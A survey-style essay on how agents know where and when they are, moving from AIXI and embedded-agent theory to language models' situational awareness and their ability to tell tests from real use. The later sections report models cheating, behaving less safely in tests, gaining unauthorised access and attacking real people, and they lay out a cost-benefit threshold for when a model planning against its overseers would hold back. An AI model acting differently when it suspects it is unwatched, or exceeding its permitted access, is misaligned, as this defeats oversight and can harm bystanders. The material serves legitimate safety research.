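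The result is surprising, but nobody has shown that joint AIXI itself fails in this environment. No program can generate the adversary's actions or joint AIXI's, so Wyeth and Hutter don't assume that joint AIXI's actions are easy to predict. However, joint AIXI may never choose the actions that cause the failure. A partial remedy is to change how the predictor uses the probability it normally reserves for the history stopping. If it divides that probability among the possible next symbols instead, it learns every environment without randomness, even against an adversary. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open problem.

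### Beliefs about universes that include oneself

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, avoid the problem by ensuring that the true history is among the agent's hypotheses. The agent has beliefs about "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions and inputs. The agent's predictions of its own actions form its self-model, and its predictions of inputs, given its actions, form its model of the environment.

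When such an agent considers an action, it conditionalizes on taking it, so the action counts as evidence about which universe it is in.

Suppose it is playing a prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that one gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agent has credence 0.45 in a universe where both cooperate, 0.45 in one where both defect, and 0.05 in each of the two where they act differently. If it conditions on its own cooperation, its credence that the other cooperates rises to 0.9. The two options are then worth

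cooperating: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7
defecting: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4,

so it cooperates. If all four universes had the same credence, its choice would tell it nothing about the other agent. Cooperating would be worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

This is evidential decision theory, and a causal decision theorist will object that the agent can't affect what the other agent does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that treating a choice as an intervention from outside makes sense only for an agent outside the world. They also prove that an agent which favours short programs will always see some connection between its own policy and its environment. A universe in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description, because the program has to appear only once.

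The agent avoids the 0/0 problem because it gives every possible action a probability above zero, but self-fulfilling predictions can still trap it. If it starts out believing that it takes the $10 only in universes where the note is worthless, it can take the $5 and never find out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any policy that doesn't use chance, some set of initial beliefs makes an agent stick to that policy. They suggest that agents may need to explore more than seems best given their beliefs, although exploring at random can be dangerous.

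To guarantee a grain of truth, they use either a reflective oracle or a related device of their own. A computer couldn't run either one exactly, and all the agents have to share the same one, so they partly agree about each other from the start.

### Which agent it is and what it will do

Knowing which thing in the world one is differs from knowing what that thing will do, and it is possible to have either kind of knowledge without the other. Each of Lewis's gods could know exactly what both gods will throw tomorrow and still not know which of them he is. A robot may be certain that it is the red one in the mirror but have no idea whether it will turn left or right at the next corner. The proposals differ in which kind of knowledge they try to explain.

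| Proposal | Self-location | Self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Hidden inside the programs that predict its inputs | None: its actions come from outside the model |
| Bridging hypotheses | Addressed | Not addressed by the bridge itself |
| Hutter's complete theory | Addressed, with a cost in bits | None: the observer only watches |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Addressed, given the agent's own code | Addressed by leaving its own outputs open |
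| Reflective oracles | Taken as given | Addressed |
| Joint AIXI | Taken as given | Attempted, without a general guarantee |
| Meulemans and colleagues' agents | Taken as given | Addressed |

Updateless decision theory would belong near infra-Bayesian physicalism, since it also looks for the places where the world runs the agent's program.

Meulemans and colleagues take an agent's location as given at one step in their mathematics. They start from a history of what every agent does and receives, and then keep only the actions and inputs of the agent whose point of view they are describing. An agent that had only the full history would have to work out which records were its own before it could use the history to predict itself.

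Suppose a robot knows that robot A turns left at the next corner with probability 0.9 and robot B with probability 0.2, and thinks it equally likely to be either. Its credence that it will itself turn left is

1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.55.

If it then turns left, its credence that it is A rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. So it needs its location to predict its action, and its action gives it evidence about its location. If it had assumed from the start that it was A, it would have made a sharper prediction, but it would have attributed a right turn to chance instead of treating it as evidence that it might be B.

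## A language model that must work out where it is being used

A company that offers a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, runs many copies of it at once, and every copy starts with the same information. Developers train the model on a huge collection of text by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and then train it further to follow instructions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. A copy helping a student in Lagos and a copy checking a contract in Oslo can therefore both use whatever the weights encode about chemistry or Roman history.

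A copy finds out about its own situation from the text of its session. This includes the developer's instructions, which often give the date, the user's messages, and the results of any searches or programs the model runs. If W stands for the weights and s for the session text so far, then

probabilities for the next word = f(W, s).

W corresponds roughly to the ship's map, and s to the ship's position and goal. The date goes in s because adding a line there takes far less computation than retraining the model every day. This fits Ismael's claim that storing the two kinds of information separately lets a system use its knowledge anywhere. Two copies with exactly the same session text are in the position of Dr Evil and his duplicate, since neither can tell which one it is.

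The line between weights and session text doesn't match the line between objective and self-locating information, however:

| | In the weights | In the session text |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Lead has atomic number 82 | The contents of a report that the user pastes in |
| Self-locating | "I am a language model"; a default year | Today's date, the user and the task |

Developers can safely train a model to assume "I am a language model" because this is true of every copy. The "I" works like Millikan's private name, which a thinker uses only for itself. Training in a default year is riskier because the year changes while the model is still in use.

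AI researchers call a model's knowledge of its own position situational awareness. *Taken out of context* (2023) defines a situationally aware model as one that knows it's a model and can recognise whether it is being tested or deployed, meaning in real use. Other researchers use the term more broadly, to include knowledge of how companies train and test their models. But some of that knowledge is objective, such as the fact that companies test models before release, which any copy could have learned in training. A model needs self-locating information to know that this particular session is a test.

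A model can also learn about itself from a description, as Lingens could from his biography. In the talk *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Ajeya Cotra said it is more impressive for a model to infer its situation from its training data than to be told it in the prompt. The experiments in *Taken out of context* tested this kind of inference. Researchers trained models on descriptions of a chatbot and then checked whether the models could behave like it without having seen any examples. Larger versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 did better.

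### The year in the weights

The people who wrote the training text each wrote from their own point in time. An article from 2023 may call the 2024 election "next year's election" and describe 2022 in the past tense. A model that learns from millions of such articles picks up their writers' position in time along with the facts.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the current year implied by a model's output in two ways. They gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the present and future forms are more likely is the current year implied by the model's use of tense. They also had models state the current year directly.

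In 13 models that had not yet received instruction training, the year implied by the verbs differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. Stating the year was a separate skill. Before instruction training, two small models gave answers that varied across ten ways of asking for the year. Afterwards, they answered 2023, the last year in the data, all ten ways.

The two years also respond differently to correction. When the researchers put a different year in the instructions, the stated year changed to match it in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by the verbs changed to match in only 1.7%. Further training on text with shifted dates brought the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. Editing the weights could shift either year, but an edit aimed at the verbs left the stated year almost unchanged.

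Lespérance and Levesque's robot stored the current time in a single equation, now = t₁, and dated everything else. These language models have two senses of "now". One is spread through what they learned about grammar, the other comes from instruction training, and the session text corrects mainly the second. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the models were fairly small and a model can read the date in its instructions and plan by it even if its verb tenses suggest another year. But van Adrichem and colleagues note that a mistaken date can make models refuse reasonable requests.

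Even a model that knows exactly when its training data ends will be wrong if it assumes that date is the present. Suppose a company releases a model six months after the data ends and runs it for 18 months. If sessions are spread evenly over that period, the average session takes place 15 months after the data ends. A copy with no date in its session should therefore guess a date well after its training data ends, based on how long such gaps usually are.

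### Telling a test from real use

Much of the research on situational awareness is about whether a model can recognise a test. If a model behaves differently in tests, its test results are a poor guide to what it will do for customers. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, has seven categories of task and more than 13,000 questions, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). In one category, models must decide whether a short piece of text comes from a test or from deployment.

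In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues built a larger set for this one question, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored nine models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out a task.

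Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, used newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They chose up to five questions for each of 12 models, because the same question may work well on one model and badly on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

These models partly relied on a misleading cue. All the judges found real sessions more convincing when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the assistant's side, although who wrote it has no bearing on whether a session is real. The wording of the question also mattered. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered correctly when asked where the session came from but almost never when asked about the motive behind it, so a language model may not treat these as the same question about where it is being used.

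A good AUROC doesn't mean that a model which suspects a test is usually right. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real sessions, which gives an AUROC of 0.8. If one session in 100 is a test, then

P(test | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.04.

If half of all sessions were tests, the answer would be 0.8. To judge its position well, a copy therefore needs both the clues in its own session and an objective fact about the world, the share of sessions that are tests.

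The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tried to find out which clues models use to tell a test from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, collected real sessions of the institute's staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant. They summarised the tasks and ran them again in a simulation, where another model played the user and made up the tool results. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing.

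The models did much better when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research at an AI company. In their reasoning, they often described the situation as sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues think this recognition may be partly unavoidable, since companies probably don't yet use models for such tasks. They add that the same tasks would raise the same suspicion in real use, so the test could still be a fair guide.

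The pairs of transcripts and many of the other measurements show whether a model can recognise that a transcript comes from a test, but not whether it takes itself to be in one. A model can do the first without the second, much as Perry's shopper knew that somebody was making a mess without realising that he was that person. Souly and colleagues therefore also loaded each session into a model's own context, as if it had just taken part, and asked whether that session had been a test. On ordinary tasks, the models reported a test about equally often for real and simulated sessions.

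### From suspecting a test to acting on it

Models also mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. In the sabotage scenarios, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it could reason in writing first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%.

These figures measure how often the models mentioned that they might be in a test, not how well they can tell tests from real use. Judging that would also require knowing how often they mention it in real sessions. If Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of those too, its mentioning a test would give no information about whether it was in one. Models that consider the possibility of a test also don't necessarily behave as though they are in one. Souly and colleagues found that models often mentioned a possible test, carried on with the task, and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

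A model may also have information about where it is being used without writing it down. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple classifier could distinguish tests from real use using only a model's internal activity. This doesn't show that the model uses the difference to decide anything.

Experiments that change what a model is told give better evidence about how it acts. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond when they meet a warning or restriction during a long task. All six models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if the description was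 wrong.

A small experiment on newer models seems to conflict with this, but the wording of its prompt may explain the difference. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line about a benchmark. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. However, the line also revealed part of the benchmark's purpose, which was to measure "agent behaviour". Fable 5.2 may have responded to that more than to being told it was in a test. The result covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

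Anthropic has looked for the same link in Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

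In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In the terms used for the absent-minded driver, this is a policy with the same entry for both situations. If a model followed it perfectly, knowing that it was in a test would not change how safely it behaved.

A language model can do real damage if it is mistaken about where it is being used. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

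In a separate incident at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reconstructed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

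### Whether a harmful plan needs a location

Some AI safety researchers argue that to plan competently against the people in charge of it, a model would need both objective information about how the world works and self-locating information about whether its actions would have effects in the real world or only in a test. Developers can hardly take away the objective information without making the model less useful, but they might be able to keep it uncertain about whether it is in a test.

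Uncertainty about whether it is being tested deters a model from a harmful act only if the expected loss outweighs the expected gain. Like Dr Evil, the model has to weigh what it would lose by the act in a test against what it would gain in real use. If the gain is nine times the loss, it should hold back only if its credence that it is in a test is above 0.9. The result also depends on how the model makes decisions, since a model that chooses a policy in advance may not use a credence about its location at all.

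Critics reply that ordinary work reveals a great deal about where a model is being used. Someone who asks for help with a publicity campaign has to describe the product and the customers, which tells the model roughly where people will use what it writes. The model learns little about which computer it is running on, but it may not need to. The agent with cameras on the ceiling and hands on carts planned well without any belief about where it was, because it knew what it could move. A language model acts mainly through what others do with its output. Critics also point out that a person who wants to cause harm can give a model both the goal and the missing information.

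The model can infer from the details of the campaign where its work will go if the request is genuine. But a tester could invent the same product and customers, so these details don't settle whether the request is genuine. Souly and colleagues' results on ordinary programming tasks suggest that models from late 2025 mostly couldn't tell whether they were being tested. Keeping newer models equally uncertain may be harder, since Li and colleagues found that each company's latest model was the best at recognising tests.
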